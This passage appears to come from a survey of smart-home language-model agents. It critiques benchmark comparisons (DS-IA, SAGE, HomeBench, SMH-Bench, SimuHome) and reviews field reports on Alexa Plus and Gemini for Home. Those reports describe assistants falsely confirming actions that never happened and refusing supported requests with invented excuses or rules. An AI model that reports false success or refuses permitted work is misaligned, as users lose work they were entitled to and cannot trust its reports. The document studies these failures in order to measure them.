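DS-IA (Dual-Stage Intent-Aware) is Jin and colleagues' own framework. In the first stage, the model reads the request and a description of the home, then judges whether the room, device and function exist for each operation. If it finds no operation it can carry out, the framework rejects the request immediately. Otherwise, the model writes commands in a second stage, using nearly the same prompt as HomeBench plus its reasoning from the first stage. The verifier then checks each command against the device registry and replaces any that fail with `error_input`.

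The first check in DS-IA, the intent check, is a judgement by the same 7-billion-parameter model that writes the commands, and it can be wrong. The second, the verifier, is an ordinary program that always detects a missing device, but it doesn't receive the request as input.

The table shows success rates in percent. The last row gives the average of each framework's five scores, weighted by the number of requests of each type in HomeBench's test set.

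| Type of request | Plain prompting | SAGE | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid single-device | 66.96 | 48.63 | 50.40 |
| Invalid single-device | 14.07 | 29.84 | 87.04 |
| Valid multi-device | 37.55 | 9.09 | 50.00 |
| Invalid multi-device | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.46 |
| Mixed multi-device | 0.49 | 1.77 | 24.49 |
| Overall, as published | 29.98 | 1.77 | 58.56 |
| Overall, recalculated | 30.0 | 29.5 | 58.5 |

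DS-IA is clearly the best of the three overall. Its two single-device scores average 69 percent, compared with 41 for plain prompting, 39 for SAGE and 50 for a program that refuses everything. But it correctly handles only half of the single-device requests that can be carried out. GPT-4o with worked examples and no framework had a higher overall score than DS-IA (66.9 percent), as did Qwen2.5-7B itself after fine-tuning.

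### Errors and mismatches in the comparison

SAGE's published overall score of 1.77 percent can't be right, because SAGE succeeds on 49 percent of one large group of requests and 30 percent of another. The same number appears in SAGE's column for mixed requests, so it may be a copying error. Jin and colleagues treat it as a finding and explain it by saying that SAGE keeps searching for a missing device until it chooses a substitute or runs out of room in its input. SAGE may well do this, but its recalculated score is level with plain prompting, so there is no collapse to explain.

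The scores for plain prompting are also reused from earlier work. All 12 figures in that row, six success rates and six F1 scores, match the ones Li and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-7B to two decimal places. Reusing published results is normal, but here it means the frameworks were tested on different sets of requests. Li and colleagues used all 17,366 test requests, while Jin and colleagues describe HomeBench as having 2,500.

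The scores appear to come from a smaller sample. No whole number of successes out of 97 invalid multi-device requests gives 38.46 percent, but 5 out of 13 does. A sample of 2,500 with HomeBench's mix would contain about 14 such requests. With 13 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 68 percent. SAGE's 9.09 percent and DS-IA's 50.00 percent on valid multi-device requests are also impossible with the full 245 requests.

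Sampling matters much less for single-device requests. A sample of 2,500 requests would include roughly 890 possible and 970 impossible single-device requests, enough to establish that DS-IA beats SAGE on the impossible ones and does worse than plain prompting on the possible ones. The 1.8-point difference between DS-IA and SAGE on possible requests could be due to chance.

HomeBench's rules put SAGE at a disadvantage too. Jin and colleagues write that SAGE lacks an explicit way to reject a request, so some of the responses scored as failures may have been questions or other reasonable replies in the wrong form. They describe one harmful failure in detail, the command to the study dehumidifier, but don't report how many others were like it.

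DS-IA and SAGE were also compared on SAGE's own benchmark of 50 tasks, this time with GPT-4o-mini. This benchmark does give credit for asking questions, but only necessary ones. If a bedroom has two lamps, one on and one off, the agent should understand "Turn on the lamp" without asking. If both are off, it should ask which one. DS-IA completed 71.4 percent of the clear tasks and SAGE completed 42.9 percent, while both handled 75 percent of the ambiguous tasks correctly.

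The more detailed results of this test contain another mismatch. On tasks that require working out which device the user means, SAGE scored 46.15 percent and DS-IA scored 69.44 percent. With at most 50 tasks, a score of 46.15 percent is possible only with a total of 13, 26 or 39 tasks, and 69.44 percent only with a total of 36, so the two frameworks were apparently not scored on the same tasks, or at least not the same number of times.

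### How much the verifier contributes

To measure the effect of the intent check, Jin and colleagues ran DS-IA without it on 1,000 requests. Success on impossible single-device requests fell only from 88.69 to 83.29 percent. These scores are consistent with 345 and 324 correct rejections out of 389. The difference of 21 requests is barely more than chance could produce.

The paper calls the reduced version DS-IA "w/o Stage 1", which suggests that the second stage kept its verifier. The reduced version's score of 83 percent also suggests this, because without the verifier the second stage resembles plain prompting, with which Qwen2.5-7B scored 14 percent. If the verifier was kept, it accounts for about 69 points of the improvement and the intent check for about five. If it was removed, almost the same prompt must have scored 83 percent in one run and 14 percent in another, and the 14 percent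 would be a poor baseline.

The number of model calls shows that the intent check, which Jin and colleagues call a "semantic firewall", let 819 of the 1,000 requests through to the second stage. It therefore stopped at most 181, fewer than half of the 389 impossible single-device requests. At least 164 of DS-IA's 345 correct rejections happened in the second stage.

The intent check may also be why DS-IA does worse on possible requests, because the verifier can't be the cause. The right command for a possible request names a real room, device and function, so it always passes the verifier. The only commands the verifier changes to `error_input` were already wrong, so it can't turn a success into a failure.

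Something else must explain the fall from 67.0 to 50.4 percent. The model may have wrongly rejected requests in the first stage, or its first-stage reasoning may have caused errors in the second. The second-stage prompt may also have lacked worked examples, which DS-IA treats as optional. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B got only 30.4 percent of these requests right in Li and colleagues' tests. Running the possible requests without the intent check would help distinguish between these explanations, but the published comparison covers only impossible requests.

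If the intent check does cause the fall, most homes would be worse off with it, because they would lose about 17 points on common requests and gain only five on rare ones. It also costs more to run, since DS-IA processed 5.8 million tokens with the check and 3.0 million without it. Jin and colleagues argue that the extra tokens are cheap because they are mostly input, while the 427,000 tokens saved in the second stage would have been expensive output. But the second stage used about 3,000 tokens per call, roughly the length of HomeBench's prompt, so most of the saved tokens must have been input too.

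### Rates before and after the verifier

In the invented household, the agent's three bad commands involved the missing oven, the study dehumidifier and the fan's speed. Adding a verifier without an intent check changes the agent's scores as follows.

| Measure | Before the verifier | After the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated devices and functions | 2/6 = 33% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Unwanted changes to the home | 1/6 = 17% | 1/6 = 17% |
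| False rejections | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Failures on invalid requests | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Success on all requests | 2/6 = 33% | 4/6 = 67% |

The success rate doubles even though the model's answers are the same. The oven and fan commands become `error_input`, which HomeBench counts as correct. The dehumidifier command passes every check and still takes effect.

If the device registry is accurate, the verifier's design guarantees a rate of zero for fabricated devices, however bad the model is. The rate measured before the verifier shows how often the model invents something, while the rate measured after it shows which mistakes reach the home. Both are useful, but the HomeBench comparison mixes them by comparing one framework's rate before a verifier with another's rate after one.

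The verifier also changes what a failure means. With plain prompting, a failure on an impossible single-device request may be a harmless command to an oven that isn't there. A working verifier rules out such commands, so the remaining failures must be commands to something real that the user didn't ask for, or faults in the form of the answer, such as an extra error mark. DS-IA fails on 13 percent of these requests, compared with 86 percent for plain prompting, but each of its failures is more likely to have consequences.

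These figures allow a rough estimate, which nobody has published, of how many of Qwen2.5-7B's failures are fabrications. It assumes that the verifier was on in the run without the intent check, and that the model wrote roughly the same commands there as with plain prompting. If so, the failure rate fell from 86 to 17 percent because 69 percent of the answers contained something that failed the lookup. About four-fifths of the failures would then be fabricated devices or functions, and the rest would be wrong-entity errors or errors of form. The estimate combines two different samples, and saved outputs would give a much better one.

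Frameworks can also differ in how they handle a failed check. DS-IA writes `error_input` without retrying. Another framework might return an error to the model and let it try again, which helps if the model has called the bedroom lamp a "light". But if the request is for a store room that doesn't exist, the model may choose the study on its second attempt, and a command that would have failed then runs on the wrong device. In Jin and colleagues' example, the intent check avoided this by rejecting the request before the model wrote any command.

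### The same models with and without tools

*SMH-Bench* provides a cleaner comparison in one respect, because all 13 models attempted the same 1,100 tasks in both settings. In the direct setting, the model receives a full description of the home and answers once. In the tool setting, it starts with a list of rooms and devices, looks up states and functions as needed, and sees the result of each command.

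Eleven of the 13 models did better with tools, by 0.2 to 15.1 points. The table gives success rates in percent, with the direct setting first in each pair.

| Model | All tasks | Commands to a single device | Ambiguous requests | Automations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 / 85.2 | 95.3 / 94.0 | 72.7 / 92.0 | 70.7 / 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9 / 79.6 | 91.3 / 94.0 | 78.0 / 84.7 | 65.3 / 49.3 |
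| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 / 84.1 | 90.7 / 93.3 | 61.3 / 91.3 | 68.7 / 68.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 / 52.1 | 81.3 / 57.3 | 60.7 / 52.0 | 38.7 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2 / 64.3 | 73.3 / 76.7 | 47.3 / 69.3 | 25.3 / 36.0 |

The effect of tools varied greatly between tasks, which the overall scores don't show. GPT-5.4's overall score dropped by 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance, but with tools it got better at ambiguous requests and much worse at automations, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects someone. MiniMax-M2.7's overall score barely changed, even though it lost 24 points on single-device commands.

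More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's improvement with tools came from ambiguous requests, which are only 14 percent of the tasks. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to understanding the home. In the direct setting, the model has to write its whole answer in JSON, and 58 of Claude's failures there were failed calls to the model or JSON that the software couldn't read, compared with none when it used tools. Those 58 tasks are 5.3 percent of the total, and the whole improvement was 7.4 percentage points. Some of them might have failed anyway, but a less strict format could have removed much of the difference.

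The benefit of tools also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Turning off reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 18.3 points in the direct setting but only 7.3 with tools. Looking things up step by step apparently partly substituted for reasoning.

These results measure success, not hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented 73 argument names in the direct setting and at most five with tools, but this comparison favours tools because the counts exclude errors that an agent recovered from.

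Limits on tool calls can also affect the result, and a framework that looks things up one at a time is particularly sensitive to them. In one failed task, the user wanted a reception room to feel welcoming for guests. The agent found four lights, used six more calls to inspect devices, and had adjusted only one light when it exceeded its limit of ten calls. However, *SMH-Bench* also presents an example of a successful run with 13 calls, so either the limit varied or it worked differently from how the failed example describes it.

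### Framework trials in SimuHome

Seo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 150 feasible scheduling requests, changing only the framework. They compared ReAct, their usual framework, with HiAgent, which adds structured memory and planning for long tasks. HiAgent did better when the schedule depended on another device finishing or when several devices had to be coordinated, but worse when the user gave a set time.

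This test of the two frameworks is fair but narrow. It had 50 requests of each kind, and every device existed, so it doesn't show whether HiAgent would reduce fabricated devices or wrong-entity errors.

In another trial, GPT-4.1 responded to vague complaints. When Seo and colleagues let the agent ask a simulated user questions, success rose from 44 to 50 percent, or three more requests out of 50. The agent asked a question in only ten of the 28 cases it had originally failed, even though its prompt encouraged it to ask. When the simulated user instead told the agent its answer was wrong and asked it to try again, success reached 54 percent.

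Both improvements are smaller than the 18 points that GPT-4.1 gained on the same requests when the simulator waited three seconds before measuring the brightness. In the second trial, the agent also got an extra attempt and was told that the first had failed. A resident could tell the agent this, but only after noticing the failure.

The choice of model can matter as much as any framework. When all models used ReAct, success on commands to a missing device ranged from 0 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to 92 percent for GPT-5.1. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on 204 successful GPT-5.1 runs raised its success rate on these commands from 8 to 30 percent. A new framework tested with a new model could therefore appear to be a great improvement even if the framework contributed nothing.

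### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of frameworks would hold seven things fixed, except any that the framework is meant to change. The table shows how well each of the three comparisons meets this standard.

| Condition | Plain prompting, SAGE and DS-IA | Direct answers and tools | ReAct and HiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Same |
| Information about the home | Full description, except SAGE, which searches | Full description or lookups | Same, through lookups |
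| Tools | Only SAGE has them | Only one setting has them | Same |
| Form of refusals and other answers | `error_input`, but SAGE has no explicit way to refuse | JSON or tool calls and text | Same |
| Retries | Only SAGE can try again | Only with tools | Allowed in both |
| Sample of requests | Full test set for plain prompting, apparently smaller for the others | Same | Same |
| Point of measurement | After a verifier only for DS-IA | Final state or answer | Final state |

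A comparison can be useful even if the systems differ in tools or information. Giving a model tools is the purpose of SAGE, and a developer choosing between complete products may only want to know which works best. But attributing the result to one feature, such as claiming that the intent check prevents hallucinations, requires comparing two systems that differ only in that feature.

For DS-IA, four versions would be enough: the second stage alone, with the intent check, with the verifier, and with both. All four should use the same prompt and answer the same possible and impossible requests. Only two require new runs of the model, because the verifier is a lookup that a researcher can apply afterwards to saved commands. Applying the same lookup to SAGE's saved answers would show how much of DS-IA's lead remains once both frameworks have a verifier.

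## Reports from smart homes in use

Users and reviewers have reported many failures by Amazon's Alexa Plus and Google's Gemini for Home, two voice assistants built on language models. They say the assistants refused requests within their abilities, reported success when they had failed, played the wrong songs and misread camera images. Neither company appears to have published an error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one because they don't know how many requests the assistants handled correctly.

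Commands to devices that the agent made up rarely appear in these reports, but they may still be common, because when one fails the user hears only an apology, a refusal or a false confirmation.

### Refusals of possible requests

In The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy describes asking Alexa Plus for a coffee from a connected Bosch machine. The assistant was supposed to run a routine, a saved set of commands, but told her it couldn't. This had happened repeatedly since she upgraded from the older Alexa, with "a different excuse almost every time". Futurism reports that it also told her it "can't actually make coffee".

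If the machine and the routine were working, these were false rejections. Some of the excuses were probably made up too, unless the fault kept changing. Agents in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* invented reasons when a tool failed without a clear signal, and the same may have happened here. If so, the original fault could be in the connection to the coffee machine, and only the explanation would be a hallucination.

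Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told The Verge why a newer assistant might fail at something the old one did reliably. Older assistants looked for a keyword and expected one to three more words after it. A language model has to write a whole function call with exactly the right syntax, and its output varies between attempts. This is consistent with a routine that fails intermittently, but Riedl was speaking generally, not diagnosing her coffee machine.

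Siegler quotes a review that describes a similar problem with a bathroom fan. The old Alexa would run the fan for 15 minutes on request, but Alexa Plus said it needed to create a routine and then didn't run the fan. Alexa Plus may never have created the routine, or it may have stored one that failed later. Scheduled commands in SimuHome can also fail silently.

Google has acknowledged false rejections in its release notes, where the assistant denies something real instead of fabricating a device. On 27 May, Google (2026) reported fewer cases in which Gemini "mistakenly claims it cannot perform a supported task", such as controlling lights. The notes for 13 April include fixes for cases where Gemini might have claimed that a list or note didn't exist.

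Other refusals are harder to classify. Horne (2026) reports in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that in September 2026, Gemini stopped turning on the air conditioning for a user of Android Auto, Google's software for cars, after months of doing so. It replied that it couldn't control smart-home devices "through Google Maps while driving". The refusal was correct if Google had withdrawn the function and otherwise was a false rejection with an invented rule, but Horne found no confirmed cause.

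### False reports of success

Earlier that month, dozens of smartwatch users complained that Gemini said it had controlled their lights, air conditioning or vacuum cleaner when nothing had happened. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the same assistant worked from a phone or smart speaker, and that the Google Home app worked on the watch. This points to a fault in how Gemini on the watch connected to the home rather than a general inability to understand the requests.

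The confirmation was false, but the language model may not have caused the error. The model could have reported success without sending a command, or other software could have sent it a false success message. Horne notes that Google later said it had fixed the problem.

In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology reviewer David Pogue describes asking Alexa Plus for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and getting a different piece. When he objected, the assistant announced that "Take Five" was now playing, but played another wrong piece. After hours of troubleshooting, he discovered that Alexa Plus was treating his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. Removing and re-adding the account solved the problem.

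Faulty account information therefore caused the wrong music to play, and the claim to be playing "Take Five" was a false report. Someone who heard only the music might have blamed the model for choosing the wrong song.

### Wrong songs, devices and homes

In November 2026, a user asked Gemini for the Beatles' song "Yellow Submarine", and it announced an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". This looks like a wrong-entity error, but the announcement told the user what the assistant had selected. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* that most such complaints came within a single day. An update in August was supposed to have improved song recognition.

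The clearest evidence of wrong-entity errors with household devices comes from Google's fixes. On 2 March 2026, Google announced "improved targeting" to control the intended device. For people with several homes, "turn off all lights" would now apply only to the current home, which implies that it had sometimes affected another. "Turn off the kitchen" would now affect only the lights. The earlier response to the kitchen command may not always have been an error, since somebody leaving the house might have meant to turn off everything in the kitchen.

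Another fix lets Gemini use the manufacturer's data to identify a device named "Table Glow" as a lamp, so that "turn on the lights" includes it. If the assistant had previously left the lamp off because its records didn't identify it as a light, the fault was in the records.

In a more obvious example from Pogue, the Alexa app registered a Sonos speaker as a smart light. An agent that tried to dim this speaker would be faithful to the device registry but wrong about the home. The command would also pass a verifier, which can only be as accurate as the registry it uses. HomeBench doesn't test for this problem because it treats the home's description as correct.

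### Misread camera images

Gemini for Home also describes what household cameras record. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* reports that Gemini repeatedly described a reviewer's dogs as deer. Telling Gemini that they were dogs made the error less frequent but didn't eliminate it. More worryingly, Gemini reported a person in the family room when the footage showed nobody.

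These hallucinations are in text, but they can now lead to actions. Since May 2026, Google has let users start automations from a description of what a camera sees, such as a raccoon near the bin. If an image description falsely included a person and the automation turned on the lights, checking the command against the registry wouldn't catch the mistake, because the command would be valid and match what the user had set up.

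In a 72-hour test for The Verge, Pattison Tuohy found the alerts about her family and animals "mostly accurate", but in December 2025 she called the feature that summarises events at home "wildly inaccurate". Both assessments could be true, because a summary combines many descriptions. If each description independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, a summary of 20 would have only a 36 percent chance of being free of errors. The summarising step could also add errors.

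### Faults that only look like hallucinations

Some failures have nothing to do with a language model. On 23 July 2026, an outage stopped Alexa from connecting with Ring security devices (Younker, 2026, *Amazon Alexa was down*). In September, some Google speakers refused to answer basic questions. At least a couple of the affected users appeared to have the older Google Assistant, and Rao (2026), in *Irritating Google Home bug refuses to answer your basic questions*, found no confirmed cases with Gemini for Home.

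Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*, reports that some speakers set duplicate timers because they picked up Gemini's spoken confirmation and treated it as a new command. The model may have responded correctly to the words it received, though a user who finds two timers might conclude that the assistant invented a request. Zhang and colleagues' definition, which includes misperceived information, could still cover the mistake if the test treats the microphone as part of the agent.

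*Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) lists more faults of this kind, including speakers that apologised for not understanding when nobody had spoken. Another bug set the alarm volume to zero, which could make a resident oversleep but need not have involved any hallucination.

### One dark lamp, five possible causes

Suppose a resident of the invented household asks the assistant to turn on the bedroom lamp, the assistant replies "Done", and the lamp stays off. Each of the following cases would look the same to the resident.

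| What happened | Command | Response to the command | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sent nothing | None | None | False report |
| The model used a name that isn't in the registry | `bedroom.light.turn_on()` | Error | Fabricated device, if synonyms count, and a false report |
| The model chose the wrong room | `kitchen.light.turn_on()` | Success | Wrong-entity error |
| The connection dropped the command without an error | `bedroom.lamp.turn_on()` | "Success", wrongly | Integration failure |
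| The registry linked the lamp's name to another device | `bedroom.lamp.turn_on()` | Success | Registry error |

Checking the kitchen would reveal the wrong-entity error if the light there had been off before. Repeating the request on a phone, as the watch users did, can narrow down the cause further. Someone would need the assistant's internal records to distinguish the remaining cases.

### Tests on Home Assistant

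Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices, provides evidence that falls between benchmark results and reports from homes in use. Users could already chat with language models through the program, but the models couldn't control devices until a release in June 2024, according to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024). Its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) says the project continues to benchmark local and cloud models to show users which work best.

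Allen Porter, a contributor, publishes tests for this purpose in *Home Assistant Datasets*, which describes synthetic homes that testers load into the real Home Assistant software. Each test lists sentences to give an agent and the device state changes that should follow. The tester sets the devices' starting states and runs the agent, and people can then rate its results as "great", "ok" or "bad".

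*Home Assistant Datasets* includes three sets of voice commands. The "assist" set has difficult cases in a medium-sized home, "assist-mini" has simple tasks for smaller models with very few devices, and "intents" uses requests from Home Assistant's software tests in a very large home. A model's scores on different sets aren't comparable because the sets differ in difficulty and number of devices.

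If the oven were missing, a test of this design could require that no device change. As in other tests of the final state, an agent that falsely claimed to have turned the oven on would pass unless the human raters also considered its reply.

Homberger and Hintermann, in *SmartEdge Assistant*, built a voice assistant on Home Assistant with a locally run language model. Their benchmark ranges from single commands to multi-step problems, and each test case specifies the home, the devices' states, the expected outcome and the criteria for judging it. The benchmark controls conditions much better than a review does, but testers chose the requests rather than sampling what residents ask for.

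### What the companies have disclosed

Before Alexa Plus launched, Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's AI team, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that hallucinations "have to be close to zero", according to Futurism. Amazon also writes in its account of the technology that language models sometimes hallucinate, and that this isn't acceptable when they control devices in the home. Neither statement includes a measured rate.

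In its release notes, Google reports that device commands became up to 40 percent faster in one update and up to 1.5 seconds faster in another, but it gives no figures for errors, describing them only as "reduced" or "improved". Google also warns that it generates the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need corrections.

When Pogue sent Amazon his list of failures, the company replied that his account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having". This may be true. Consumer Reports' reviewer called the natural voice control of devices perhaps their favourite change in Alexa Plus, and Pattison Tuohy chose the assistant as her smart-home software of the year despite the coffee machine. But Amazon's reply included no figures to support this.

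### What it would take to calculate a rate

Pogue's test comes closest to measuring a rate, because he counted his requests. Alexa Plus got about half of 135 tasks right. The tasks weren't a random sample of requests, since he took many of them from Amazon's list of things to try, and they included shopping and general questions as well as device control. One faulty Spotify login also made several music requests fail, so the failures weren't independent. The margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 8 percentage points, therefore doesn't apply.

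Forum complaints are even less suitable for measuring rates, because dozens of complaints from watch owners could come from a bug that affected nearly everyone or one that affected very few. Horne's article includes a reader poll with 598 votes, in which 29 percent called Gemini on Android Auto "too chatty and unreliable", but readers chose whether to vote, and that answer combines two complaints.

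Reports like these can show that a failure happens and the harm it causes, such as hours of troubleshooting or a false alarm about an intruder. Calculating a rate would require the following records from a company.

| Record | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Total number of requests, with a random sample | Estimating how common each error is |
| Device registry at the time of each request | Finding fabricated devices and functions |
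| Every command, before and after any verifier | Separating what the model invented from what reached the home |
| Each device's response and its state shortly afterwards | Finding failed connections |
| The assistant's reply | Finding false reports and refusals |
| A person's judgement of what the user wanted | Finding wrong-entity errors and false rejections, and estimating the share of impossible requests |

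The company would have to publish the share of impossible requests alongside the error rate, because the error rate depends on that share. It would also have to specify the date and the type of device, because Google switched Gemini for Home to a newer model in May 2026 and the watch bug affected only one way of reaching the assistant.

A registry lookup can't find wrong-entity errors, so people would have to look for them in a large sample of requests. If one request in 1,000 had such an error, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent of its value.

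Privacy is a good reason not to publish the requests themselves, but a company could release totals. Amazon has at least some of the necessary records, because its engineers, with Pogue's permission, searched his entire history with the assistant for the causes of his problems.

Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains how to rate any camera description with a thumbs up or down, and since May 2026 Google's smart displays have shown the same buttons after most voice requests. Users decide when to rate, so the share of thumbs down isn't an error rate. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would reduce this bias if most of them answered. It still wouldn't catch every false report, since a user in another room who asks for the bedroom lamp to be turned on may give a thumbs up without knowing that it is still off.
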